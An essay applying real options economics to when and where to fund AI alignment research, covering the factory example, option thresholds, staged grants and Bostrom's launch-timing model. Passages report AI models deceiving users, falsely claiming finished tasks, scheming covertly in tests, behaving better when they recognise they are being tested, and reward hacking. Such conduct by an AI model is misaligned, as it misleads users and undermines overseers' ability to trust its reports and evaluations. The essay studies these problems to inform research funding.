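# When to invest in alignment for future AI systems versus current ones: a real options analysis

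## What is the choice between current and future systems?

Alignment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Commercial AI models already sometimes deceive their users or claim to have finished tasks that they have not. Alignment may also become much harder, because companies are trying to build systems more capable than the people who would have to supervise them. Researchers can work on current models or prepare for those much stronger systems. Funders can also hold their money until it is clearer what to fund.

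Choosing among these is an investment decision under uncertainty. Nobody knows when much stronger systems will arrive, how they will work, or which of today's results will still hold for them. Economists treat the option to delay such a commitment as an asset with its own value. Applying their theory requires specifying exactly what is being delayed, because arguments over alignment budgets often treat separate choices as one.

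### Two kinds of alignment work

Current-system work is alignment research that aims to make today's AI models behave better, for example by training a released model not to deceive. In 2025, OpenAI researchers taught two of the company's models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. The models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested, so the roughly thirtyfold drop probably overstates the real improvement.

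*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader attempt. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good answers. The researchers took an otherwise ordinary training run and added a small share of conversations that test honesty, openness to correction and similar traits. They then compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of computing. The model trained with these conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). When the researchers used only conversations about health, behaviour in other areas improved too.

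Measuring models is also work on current systems, and developers have to repeat it with each release. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that it was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but slightly worse on misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model.

Preparatory work is alignment research done now for AI systems much stronger than today's. Its best-known problem is supervision. Current training methods rely on people, or on models that people trust, to tell good answers from bad ones. This stops working if the system is so much more capable than its judges that a bad answer looks good to them. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

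Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment researchers launched in June 2026, wants to support methods of this kind with proofs. Its launch post describes the goal as an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level once quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Theorists have such guarantees for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which all the leading models use. Resolution aims to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. Real training may still fall short, and the post notes that debate is useless if the honest outcome is stable in theory but practical training never reaches it.

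Other preparatory work concerns how training shapes behaviour in situations the training did not include. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), focuses on the risk that a model scores well on its training objective and then acts unsafely when its inputs change or human oversight fails. A theory that predicted such failures would be useful for today's models, but far more useful for a system that nobody could safely test by trial and error.

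Some people would not call all of this alignment. *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a 2026 forum post, uses "production alignment" for making current models behave well and says that few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A commenter on the post estimates that perhaps a few hundred people do direct alignment work and expects many of these researchers' techniques to stay important as models get stronger. The disagreement is partly about what the word "alignment" covers and partly about how much of today's work will still be useful later.

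### When to spend, and which system to aim at

Someone who says it is too early to work on superintelligence could mean that the money should wait, or that it should go to current models this year. The first recommendation is about when to spend resources (timing), and the second is about which system the work is for (target).

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people see distant threats poorly, which he calls nearsightedness, so an hour of work on a threat tends to be worth more later, when they know what it looks like. He also gives several reasons to act early. Changing course or improving one's own skills brings benefits for longer if done sooner. Early effort can recruit people or raise money, which multiplies the effort available afterwards. Some research also has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done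 in sequence. Ord guessed that specific research done at the time could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value. I would not apply those ratios in 2026, because he was writing when most of the risk seemed decades away, but his list of effects has held up better.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the value of planning for three futures, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. Its two authors each estimated how good the future would be in each case, provided that AI does not take over. The 2035 future is worth 29% more than the 2027 one by one set of estimates and 54% more by the other. Leaving aside how likely each future is, a team would therefore do more good by planning for 2027 only if it could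 cut the risk of takeover in that future by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for every point it could cut by planning for 2035. Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start work immediately could plausibly achieve this larger reduction, and that funders probably could not. Both authors also say that they could easily have ranked a different future first if they had made their estimates on a different day.

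A funder who has decided which systems to target must still decide when to invest. Even one planning for 2035 may have to start now because, as Forethought points out, putting off long-run work can have drawbacks.

Alignment work can be done now or later, and it can target current or future systems. Only three of these four combinations are useful, because there is no point in waiting to improve today's model until another has replaced it.

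| Choice | What this year's resources do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Current-system work now | Improve and test models in use, for example by training against deception | Whether the results hold for stronger models |
| Preparatory work now | Develop methods for systems that do not exist yet, such as debate | Whether the eventual system resembles the one researchers had in mind |
| Save and decide later | Buy no research, and stay available for either kind | Whether there will be time, and people, to use them |

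Many projects belong in two rows. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble protects today's users and might also help with stronger systems. Some researchers align the next generation of models mainly so that those models can help align their successors. Work on future systems can also help current ones. Resolution expects some ideas from long-horizon theory to improve existing language models in the near term. A project that serves both purposes is worth more than either row suggests, and delaying it loses more. But almost any project can be described as dual-purpose in a grant application. One test is whether the researchers would design the project differently if they cared only about the stronger system. If they would, the benefit to that system is at best a by-product.

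### Who decides, and what each can postpone

AI laboratories have the least freedom to postpone work on current systems, because their models are already acting in the world. In July 2026, OpenAI described incidents with a new model that worked on long tasks. The company could not realistically have waited a year to learn more before responding. It paused the model's internal use, rebuilt the monitoring around whole sequences of actions, and turned the failures it had observed into new tests.

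A laboratory can postpone its next model as well as preparatory research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A laboratory can therefore gain some weeks for alignment work by delaying a model, but it 

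loses ground to competitors.

Philanthropic funders are at the other extreme, since they can spend later what they don't spend now. They can also commit part of their money and hold the rest. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant with a base of $108 million and a further $52 million conditional on hiring success and computing needs. Nearly a third of the total therefore depends on information that only the project's first stage will produce. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, which suggests that a funder who waits can still move quickly.

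Saved money can be spent quickly if there is somebody to fund. Resolution's founders had already spent years on this research, and in their launch post they list the shortage of experienced people for founding teams as a bottleneck on spending. Saving money today does not train the researchers it will later pay for. This seems to me the main practical weakness of saving, and the amount saved doesn't reflect it.

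A government institute is an intermediate case. Britain's AI Security Institute could direct £30 million to outside researchers through its Alignment Project, but a public body usually has to spend its budget within a fixed period and cannot build up an endowment. It can move staff between testing current models and longer-term research. Its advice to ministers is harder to defer, because it doesn't control when policy decisions are made. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist and now chief scientist at Resolution, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. If so, a nonprofit could not easily fill in for an institute that stayed quiet.

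An individual researcher cannot save a year of alignment research in 2027 and do two years' worth in 2028. But a researcher can use the year for something that lasts, such as learning a skill, training other people, or earning money to give away later. These are the early investments that Ord favoured. A researcher can also choose where to work. Irving argues that laboratories already employ so many safety researchers that one more would usually add more in a government or a nonprofit. He was recruiting for a nonprofit at the time, but the argument from diminishing returns does not depend on that.

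### What decides the answer

If a funder takes a year to decide whether to invest in alignment for current models, the current models by then will be ones that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The next day Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Counting releases exaggerates the change, since Neon scored only one point above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' index.

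Most disagreement about what to do comes from three disputes. The first is about urgency, which depends on when much stronger systems arrive and how long the research needs. Irving's guess for superintelligence is two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the field is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research. The case for saving depends on the gap between those two dates. Saving can still make sense if stronger systems arrive early, provided the remaining research is quick, and it can still be risky if they arrive late but the research takes decades.

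People also dispute carry-over, the fraction of a result's value that survives the move to the next model generation. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that developers can use models to monitor other models because models show no very significant scheming or collusion so far, and that there is reason to hope this will last. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The article disagrees with him, as does Irving, who expects a sharp change when models overtake their supervisors and notes that all the existing evidence comes from before that point. If the optimists are right, work on current systems already achieves most of what preparatory work is meant to achieve, whereas Irving's view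 implies that even a long record of good results on current models could be very weak evidence about the systems that matter most.

The last dispute is about commitments that are hard to leave. A funder might plan to support work on current systems for two years and then switch, but by then it will have teams with particular skills, managers with particular goals, and a stream of urgent problems. Resolution's founders stayed outside the laboratories partly because they thought researchers there struggle to resist urgent work on current models, and they worry that the same will happen in their own organisation. Preparatory work can also be hard to leave. A theory group of 40 to 80 staff, the size Resolution hopes to reach in two years, will not readily disband if its theory turns out to fit the wrong kind of system. These risks favour holding some money back. But a serious enough alignment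 failure may also be irreversible, and a funder who had waited to avoid a bad commitment would then have lost the chance to invest later.

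## What is a real option, and when does waiting have value?

Business schools teach a simple rule for investing, which is to go ahead with a project if its net present value (NPV) is positive. The NPV is what the project will bring in, counting later money for less than money today, minus what it costs. At an interest rate of 10%, 110 due in a year has a present value of 100, because 100 in the bank would grow to 110 by then.

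Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that the NPV rule fails for most major investments. The money is usually a sunk cost, meaning the investor cannot get it back, and the investor can usually delay the decision. Investing today therefore gives up the chance to invest later with better information, and the NPV rule omits the value of that chance. Economists call this chance a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make a real-world investment later. According to *Real Options Analysis*, Stewart Myers coined the term in 1977 when he applied the pricing of financial options to investments such as multi-stage research.

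### The factory example

The standard illustration comes from *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal chances, and stay there. Interest is 10%. The expected price is 200 in every year, so building now is worth

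NPV = −1,600 + 200 + 200/1.1 + 200/1.1² + … = −1,600 + 2,200 = 600.

By the usual rule the owner should build. But suppose she waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. Half the time she spends nothing and earns nothing. The other half she pays 1,600 for a factory that is by then worth 3,300, so the plan is worth

½ × (3,300 − 1,600)/1.1 ≈ 773.

Waiting is better by about 173. It costs her the first sale of 200 but saves about 145 in interest on the building cost, a net loss of about 55. But waiting also lets her avoid spending 1,600 on a factory that turns out to be worth 1,100. An even chance of avoiding that loss of 500 a year from now is worth about 227 today.

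The gain from waiting comes entirely from avoiding the bad outcome. If the high price were 400 instead of 300, waiting would still be better by 173, because an owner who built today would collect the extra revenue too. If the low price were 150 instead of 100, the factory would be worth 1,650 even after a fall. She would then build whichever way the price moved, so waiting to find out would lose her 55. Similarly, an alignment funder is justified in holding back a grant only if there is a realistic outcome in which the funder would regret having made it, however uncertain the future is.

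Waiting also stops being worthwhile if the investment is good enough. Pindyck varies the same example, using sums half the size. Scaled to the sums used here, his results imply that the owner should build at once if the factory costs less than about 1,283, or if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

### Conditions for waiting to have value

Waiting has value only when the investment is irreversible, its payoff is uncertain, information about the payoff will arrive, and the investor can delay.

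If the owner could sell the factory back next year for the full 1,600, building now would be worth 827, more than the 773 from waiting, because she could earn the first year's revenue and still escape a price fall. But waiting can be the better plan even if she could recover part of her investment. In this example, it remains better unless she could recover more than 1,480 of the 1,600.

If the price were certain to stay at 200, delay would lower the project's value from 600 to 545. It would do the same if the price were going to change but the owner had to choose before finding out. The second case matters for alignment, where people often go from "we are very uncertain" to "we should wait". The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that there is nothing to gain from delay if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A funder who does not know whether debate will work on superintelligent systems, and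 will know no more next year, has no informational reason to hold the money back.

Waiting also has value only if delay is possible. Pindyck gives an expiring patent and a market with room for only one firm as examples where it is not, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies option theory to the race to build general AI. Delay may also let harm accumulate. The OECD notes that postponing climate policy avoids an irreversible cost but risks irreversible warming, so irreversibility can also be a reason to act early.

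None of this depends on the investor disliking risk. The factory owner cares only about expected values, and she still waits.

### Two different option values

Environmental economists reached a similar idea. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues wild land. A government that wants to clear a forest for farming can estimate the value of the crops fairly well but may know little about the value of the forest. If it preserves the forest for now, it can learn more and still clear the land later, but it cannot undo the clearing. Economists call this extra value of preservation the quasi-option value.

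Quasi-option value differs from the option value of Dixit and Pindyck. Fisher (1997) examined how the two concepts relate in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and claimed in a later version that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003) found flaws in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. Michael Hanemann, also named in that title, developed the quasi-option value further.

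Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives exact definitions:

- The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to somebody who has already decided to postpone. In the factory example it is the value of waiting with the news minus the value of waiting without it, or 773 − 545 ≈ 227.
- The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone and learn, compared with the better of investing now and never investing. Here it is 773 − 600 ≈ 173. If postponing would not help, it is zero.

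Mensink and Requate connect the two by adding a pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from delay when nobody learns anything. In the example, this value is about −55, and adding it to 227 gives 173.

Confusing the two can lead to the wrong decision, because the quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If the factory cost 1,200 instead of 1,600, learning would be worth about 45 to an owner who waits, because she could avoid paying 1,200 for a factory that turns out to be worth 1,100. But the delay itself would cost her about 91, so she should build now. Almost any alignment grant has some quasi-option value, because next year's news could show that it was a bad idea. That doesn't justify delay without an estimate of what would be lost by waiting. Even reference works can confuse the two measures. The OECD chapter first describes quasi-option value as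 the value of information gained by delay, then defines it as the gain from waiting over the better immediate commitment, which is the Dixit–Pindyck measure.

There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the compensation they implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. It would be unwise to assume that option value is either a minor correction or the main consideration in alignment.

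### How far must benefits exceed costs?

Real uncertainty lasts longer than a year. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) worked out when to invest if the investor can wait indefinitely while the project's value keeps changing. They assumed that the value follows geometric Brownian motion, meaning it moves by random percentages around a steady trend. The investor always knows what the completed project would be worth today but can't know what it will be worth tomorrow.

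The best policy is to wait until the value reaches a threshold V* and then invest:

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the present value of the completed project, and V* is the value at which to invest.
- I is the sunk cost of investing.
- r is the risk-free interest rate.
- δ is the payout rate, the share of the project's value that an investor forgoes each year by not owning it yet. It plays the part of the dividend that the holder of a share option does not receive.
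- σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V.
- β is a number above 1 that summarises the other rates. The closer it is to 1, the higher the threshold.

The threshold V* follows from two requirements. The option to invest is worth A × V^β, where A is a constant, and at V* this must equal the net payoff from investing, V* − I. At that point the option's value must also rise one for one with V, as the payoff does, because otherwise the investor could do better by investing slightly earlier or later. The second requirement gives β × A × V*^(β−1) = 1. Substituting this into the first gives V*/β = V* − I, which rearranges to V* = β/(β−1) × I.

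With r and δ both at 4% and volatility of 20%, β is exactly 2 and the threshold is twice the cost. An investor who followed the NPV rule would put money in at half the value that justifies it. At 40% volatility β falls to about 1.37, and the project has to be worth 3.7 times its cost. The payout rate matters as much as volatility does, as the formula shows when r stays at 4%:

| Payout rate (δ) | Threshold at 20% volatility | Threshold at 40% volatility |
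|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 × cost | 3.7 × cost |
| 8% | 1.4 × cost | 2.3 × cost |
| 25% | 1.1 × cost | 1.4 × cost |

The "twice the cost" result depends on a low payout rate, which people who cite it tend to leave out. If a project loses a quarter of its value for each year of delay, even very high volatility justifies waiting for only a modest margin over cost. If the payout rate is zero, the project is never worth starting, because the investor could keep the option forever and lose nothing by waiting.

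### From the factory to alignment research

The parts of an option correspond to parts of a decision about preparatory work.

| Part of the option | In the factory example | In preparatory alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | A working factory | The harm that a research programme would prevent if it began today |
| Exercise cost | The 1,600 to build it | Money, computing and researchers' time that nobody can recover |
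| Expiry | None | The date after which results would come too late to use |
| Benefit lost by waiting | The first year's sale | A year of findings, trained people and protection |
| Volatility | A price of 300 or 100 | How far a year's news could move the estimate of the programme's worth |

The mapping helps explain why the two kinds of alignment work deserve different treatment. Work on a current model delivers almost all its direct benefit while that model is in use, often less than a year. Its payout rate is so high that the investment threshold is barely above the cost, so the ordinary NPV rule is nearly right. A method for supervising superintelligence protects nobody directly until such a system is close. If that is decades away, the payout rate may be low and the threshold high. If it is two or three years away and the research takes that long, a year's delay could lose most of the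 value, and the case for waiting looks much weaker.

Waiting also has a drawback, because money held back does not train researchers. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models companies that can adopt AI fully, run a small trial, or wait. A trial is better than waiting only if the abilities it builds are worth more than it costs. Small grants that train researchers could meet the same condition, and some of the uncertainty about a research programme can be resolved only by doing part of the research.

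The first problem with the analogy is that alignment research has no market price, whereas an oil company can watch the price of oil. Pindyck's main derivation needs a traded asset, or mix of assets, that moves with the project's value, so that investors' valuation of the risk can be inferred from its price. Without one, an investor can still solve the problem with a chosen discount rate, but Pindyck notes that no theory supplies the correct rate without restrictive assumptions about the investor's preferences. Alignment research has no such asset, and even the people doing it can't observe its value. As Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe. A funder can enter 40% for volatility in the formula, but both that figure and the estimate of value it applies to would be guesses.

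The expiry date is unknown too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that several independent methods have moved towards earlier dates while experts still disagree on substantive grounds. It warns that under the shortest credible timelines many preparations may not mature in time. Option theory can deal with some of this. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant chance of the opportunity becoming worthless has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In their example, with no expected growth in the project's value, raising the rate from 2% to 5% lowers the threshold from 2.00 to 1.56 times the cost, so a 3% yearly chance of losing the opportunity would do the same. (They hold the project's expected growth fixed. Pindyck fixes the payout rate instead, and in his version a higher interest rate raises the threshold.)

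When an investor faces a known deadline, waiting to learn is valuable at first but becomes less so as the deadline approaches, because there is less time left to learn. *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning* (Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal, 2018) models this for an oil field whose reserves the investor gradually learns. An alignment funder does not know how close the deadline is.

The payoff is also harder to value, because most of it is harm that does not happen. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the hazard of every later model. His scenario uses a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from the AI Futures Project. If research halves the hazard throughout, the chance falls to 50%, and a second halving brings it to 29%. The first halving thus removes 25 percentage points and the second removes 21, so the value of one programme depends on what everybody else achieves.

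To compare such a benefit with its cost, a funder has to assign a monetary value to a percentage point of catastrophe risk. Gan avoids this by reporting risk separately from the value of AI services that customers lose. Success is also harder to observe than it is for a factory owner, who sees the revenue. A funder who sees no catastrophe cannot easily tell whether the research prevented one. I would therefore use the formula to see which assumptions make waiting more or less attractive, but I would not trust it to give a threshold for an actual grant.

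### When a staged decision is not an option

Funders often describe a small first grant as buying an option on a larger programme. Adner and Levinthal (2004) warn in *What Is Not a Real Option* that splitting an investment into stages does not make it a real option. The flexibility comes from being able to stop, so if nobody will stop the project when the news is bad, the investor has committed to the full cost and is only paying it in instalments.

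Adner and Levinthal give several reasons why companies fail to stop projects. A team can prove that its project works but can hardly ever prove that it doesn't, because a missed target shows only that the team did not reach it with the time and money it had. Somebody can always propose another approach or another use for the results. Most projects also have no natural expiry date that would force a decision. And the people involved want different things. An executive with twenty projects can lose one without much harm, but the manager of that one may lose a career. Adner and Levinthal describe this as the difference between holding the option and being the option. Staff at one technology firm had a "death row" of projects that kept surviving after the company had formally agreed to end them.

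Alignment research is vulnerable to all of this. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a forum post, defends continuing research of doubtful value because a programme is much easier to stop than to start. A commenter replies that the opposite is often true once people are paid for the work, especially if outsiders find it hard to judge. Work on asymptotic guarantees fits that description well, since few people outside the field can assess it and failing to find a proof never shows that none exists. Even Resolution's grant, which makes part of the money conditional, ties that part to hiring and computing needs, so the conditions test whether the organisation can use more money rather than whether its theory is right.

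Adner and Levinthal propose fixing a project's scope, deadline and grounds for stopping before it starts. They admit that such strict rules also end projects that have failed at their original aim but found something better. For example, a team that set out to prove a guarantee for debate might fail but discover a serious flaw in how laboratories supervise their current models. For such open-ended research, they suggest planning a sequence of experiments on the most promising paths and no longer describing the work as an option. Saving money is closer to a true option than a staged grant is, because a funder that saves its money and then decides against a programme has no team to dismiss. If a funder cannot name a result that would end a staged grant, the grant should be judged on the full cost of the programme, with no credit for flexibility.

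## Do we learn more by waiting or by doing research?

Holding money back only helps if the funder knows more when they spend it later. Funders can learn some things just by waiting, even if nobody does alignment research. A funder who does nothing until 2028 will still find out what kind of AI systems companies are building then. Other things they can learn only if somebody does the research, which is called learning by doing. Nobody will find out whether debate works as a method of supervision unless somebody tries it, so a funder who waits for the answer may never get it.

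### Ord's five effects

Ord's 2014 essay argues for waiting with the example of a researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that AI was not the most important risk, that she chose the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy would have been more useful. She acted reasonably, but she could have achieved more by working later, when she could see the threat better. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, and it is the only one of his five effects that favours delay.

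He guesses that early research could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because several discounts of this kind combine. An early researcher might address the wrong risk, address the right one in the wrong way, duplicate what others would have done, or lack tools that later make the job easy. These discounts multiply, so if each one cut the value of early work in half, the four together would leave it worth a sixteenth of the same work done later.

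The other four effects favour acting early:

- Course setting means working out what to aim at and changing direction if necessary. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists in one risk when it should be building up more flexible resources. The sooner it notices, the less it wastes.
- Self-improvement pays off for longer if it comes first, which is why people usually get a degree at the start of a career. An organisation can also improve itself, for instance by becoming less likely to collapse. Ord counts only lasting improvements that need little upkeep.
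- Growth increases the labour available later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.
- Serial depth, the need to do some research steps in sequence, was the effect Ord was least sure of. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, which would not justify starting decades early.

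Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. If Irving's guess that superintelligence is two to three years away is more accurate, growth and nearsightedness both matter less in Ord's comparison. At a real return of 3%, savings would grow by about 9% in three years instead of doubling, and a recruitment drive would have little time to compound. Alignment funders have also already decided which risk to work on, so the first of the four discounts for nearsightedness mostly disappears. With the same illustrative numbers, early work would then be worth an eighth as much as later work.

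Ord also allowed for exceptions. Early research on a specific risk may be the only way to find out whether the risk is credible or which part of it to focus on. It can also make a field academically respectable, and a movement that stays abstract for too long may struggle to raise money or keep its members. He classed all of this as course setting or growth because its value lies in its effect on later work. The first exception, learning by doing, limits how far nearsightedness can justify delay. The researcher in his example might have learned which risk was most serious just by waiting, but she could not have learned which approach to AI safety worked unless somebody had tried the approaches.

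In a later postscript, Ord added another reason to start early, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each extra piece of work will have mattered more. Ord thought this effect could be large. Some early research is therefore worth doing as a hedge, even if the danger will probably come late.

### Is late research worth ten times more?

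The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar estimate in a 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. The post criticised him and argued that safety researchers should speed up AI only if the case for doing so is overwhelming. Christiano replied that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. He expected investment in safety to rise as the risks became more immediate, and safety research to become much more useful. He also thought it fairly likely that people would say in hindsight that really good safety work had started only once there were systems in which to study the risks.

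Christiano was discussing the speed of AI progress, and he gave no calculation for the tenfold figure. He added that the average difference was smaller than tenfold. If most early work is worth less than a tenth of late work but the average is higher, some early work must be far better than the rest. Suppose nine out of ten early projects are each worth a twentieth of a late project, and the tenth is worth as much as a late one. Early work is then worth about a seventh of late work on average, and a funder who could recognise the good project would have no reason to wait. The estimate is also nearly four years old. Researchers in 2026 can study deception and reward hacking in models that people use, so some of the improvement Christiano expected may already have happened.

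How much a funder can achieve by investing late also depends on whether extra researchers can make up for lost time. In the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, one commenter rejects the view that alignment research must proceed in sequence while work on AI capabilities can run in parallel, saying that its proponent gave no real evidence or argument. Ord has similar doubts about serial depth. Neither had measured serial depth for alignment research, and it probably differs between a long mathematical proof and a set of experiments.

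*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, gives a reason to start early even if late research is far more productive. It concerns crunch time, the period just before and during the arrival of AI that can do most AI research itself. If AI systems add their own research to what people produce, a year of human research today will make little difference to the total. But what the AI systems can do may be limited by the people who have to direct the work and judge the results. Someone who has worked on a problem can do this much as a supervisor does for a graduate student. In the post's simplified model, research experience gained today is then worth ten times as much in crunch time.

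Suppose a funder can pay for a year of one person's research now or for a year of an extra researcher's work in crunch time, and that the early findings are worth a tenth as much as the late ones. Suppose also that crunch time lasts a year and that the first person will work through it whichever option the funder chooses. Paying now is better only if the experience raises that person's output in crunch time by more than 90%. A newcomer might gain that much from a year of research, but a veteran probably would not. This comparison is biased toward saving because it assumes the funder could find an equally good extra researcher at short notice.

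### Learning from the decisive system

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the idea that researchers will learn fastest once the system that matters exists. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, asks when to launch superintelligence if delay makes the launch safer but people meanwhile die of diseases that superintelligence might cure. In his first version with a choice of date, the chance that the launch kills everybody falls by a constant proportion g each year. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

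t* = (1/λ) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + λ)/(m₀ − m₁)], where λ = −ln(1 − g).

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today. The yearly death rate is m₀ now and m₁ after a successful launch. Bostrom sets them at 1/40 and 1/1,400, which correspond to remaining life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

With p₀ at 50%, the formula gives these delays:

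| Yearly fall in the risk (g) | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Launch delays are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people lose more by waiting than they gain, and if it improves very fast, they soon have most of the benefit. In this model the risk falls because researchers work throughout the delay, so waiting to launch is quite different from a funder leaving money in the bank.

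Bostrom then drops the assumption of a constant rate. He divides the future into a period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy and a period after, when people could deploy it but may choose to pause.

| Phase | When | Assumed safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before AGI is ready | Moderate |
| 2a | The first weeks or months afterwards | Very rapid |
| 2b | Roughly the next year | Fast |
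| 2c | Several more years | Moderate |
| 2d | Indefinitely after that | Very slow |

In Phase 1, researchers can develop theories and study weaker systems, but they do not know which algorithms the final system will use. In Phase 2, they can run the real system in a confined setting, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers use up the easy improvements. For many settings, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years once AGI is ready. In some, it is worth hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the faster progress.

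Bostrom assumes these phases and supports them with argument instead of data. The argument is plausible for failures that researchers can provoke and observe safely, but weaker for a system that hides its faults. OpenAI's models may have behaved better in scheming tests partly because they recognised that they were being tested, and a more capable system could recognise tests more reliably.

The model also fixes the pace of each phase in advance, so progress in Phase 2 does not depend on what people did in Phase 1. In practice it probably would, because researchers would need ways of examining the system, experience of earlier failures and a plan for what to test first. Without this preparation, they might spend the first weeks of Phase 2 assembling a team. A funder who accepts Bostrom's curve therefore has reason both to save money for Phase 2 and to pay now for whatever would make Phase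 2 productive.

#### Safety tests

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when Phase 2 begins. The chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the test fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. On these assumptions, the average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the first test. The estimate then falls to about 24% after a pass or rises to about 64% after a failure.

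With tests, the best plan is to launch if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. Safe systems then launch earlier than they would without tests, and dangerous ones launch later. The tests detect very dangerous systems well but measure moderate risks poorly. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so it would take many tests to tell them apart.

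#### Limits for a research funder

Bostrom models when to launch AI, rather than when to fund research, from the standpoint of people alive today. For them, delay is harmful because about 170,000 people die every day. His simplest model, in which the only choice is to launch now or never, favours launching even if the chance that everyone dies is just under 97%. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a far longer delay. That would change the length of the best pause but not where safety progress is fastest, and the latter matters more to a research funder.

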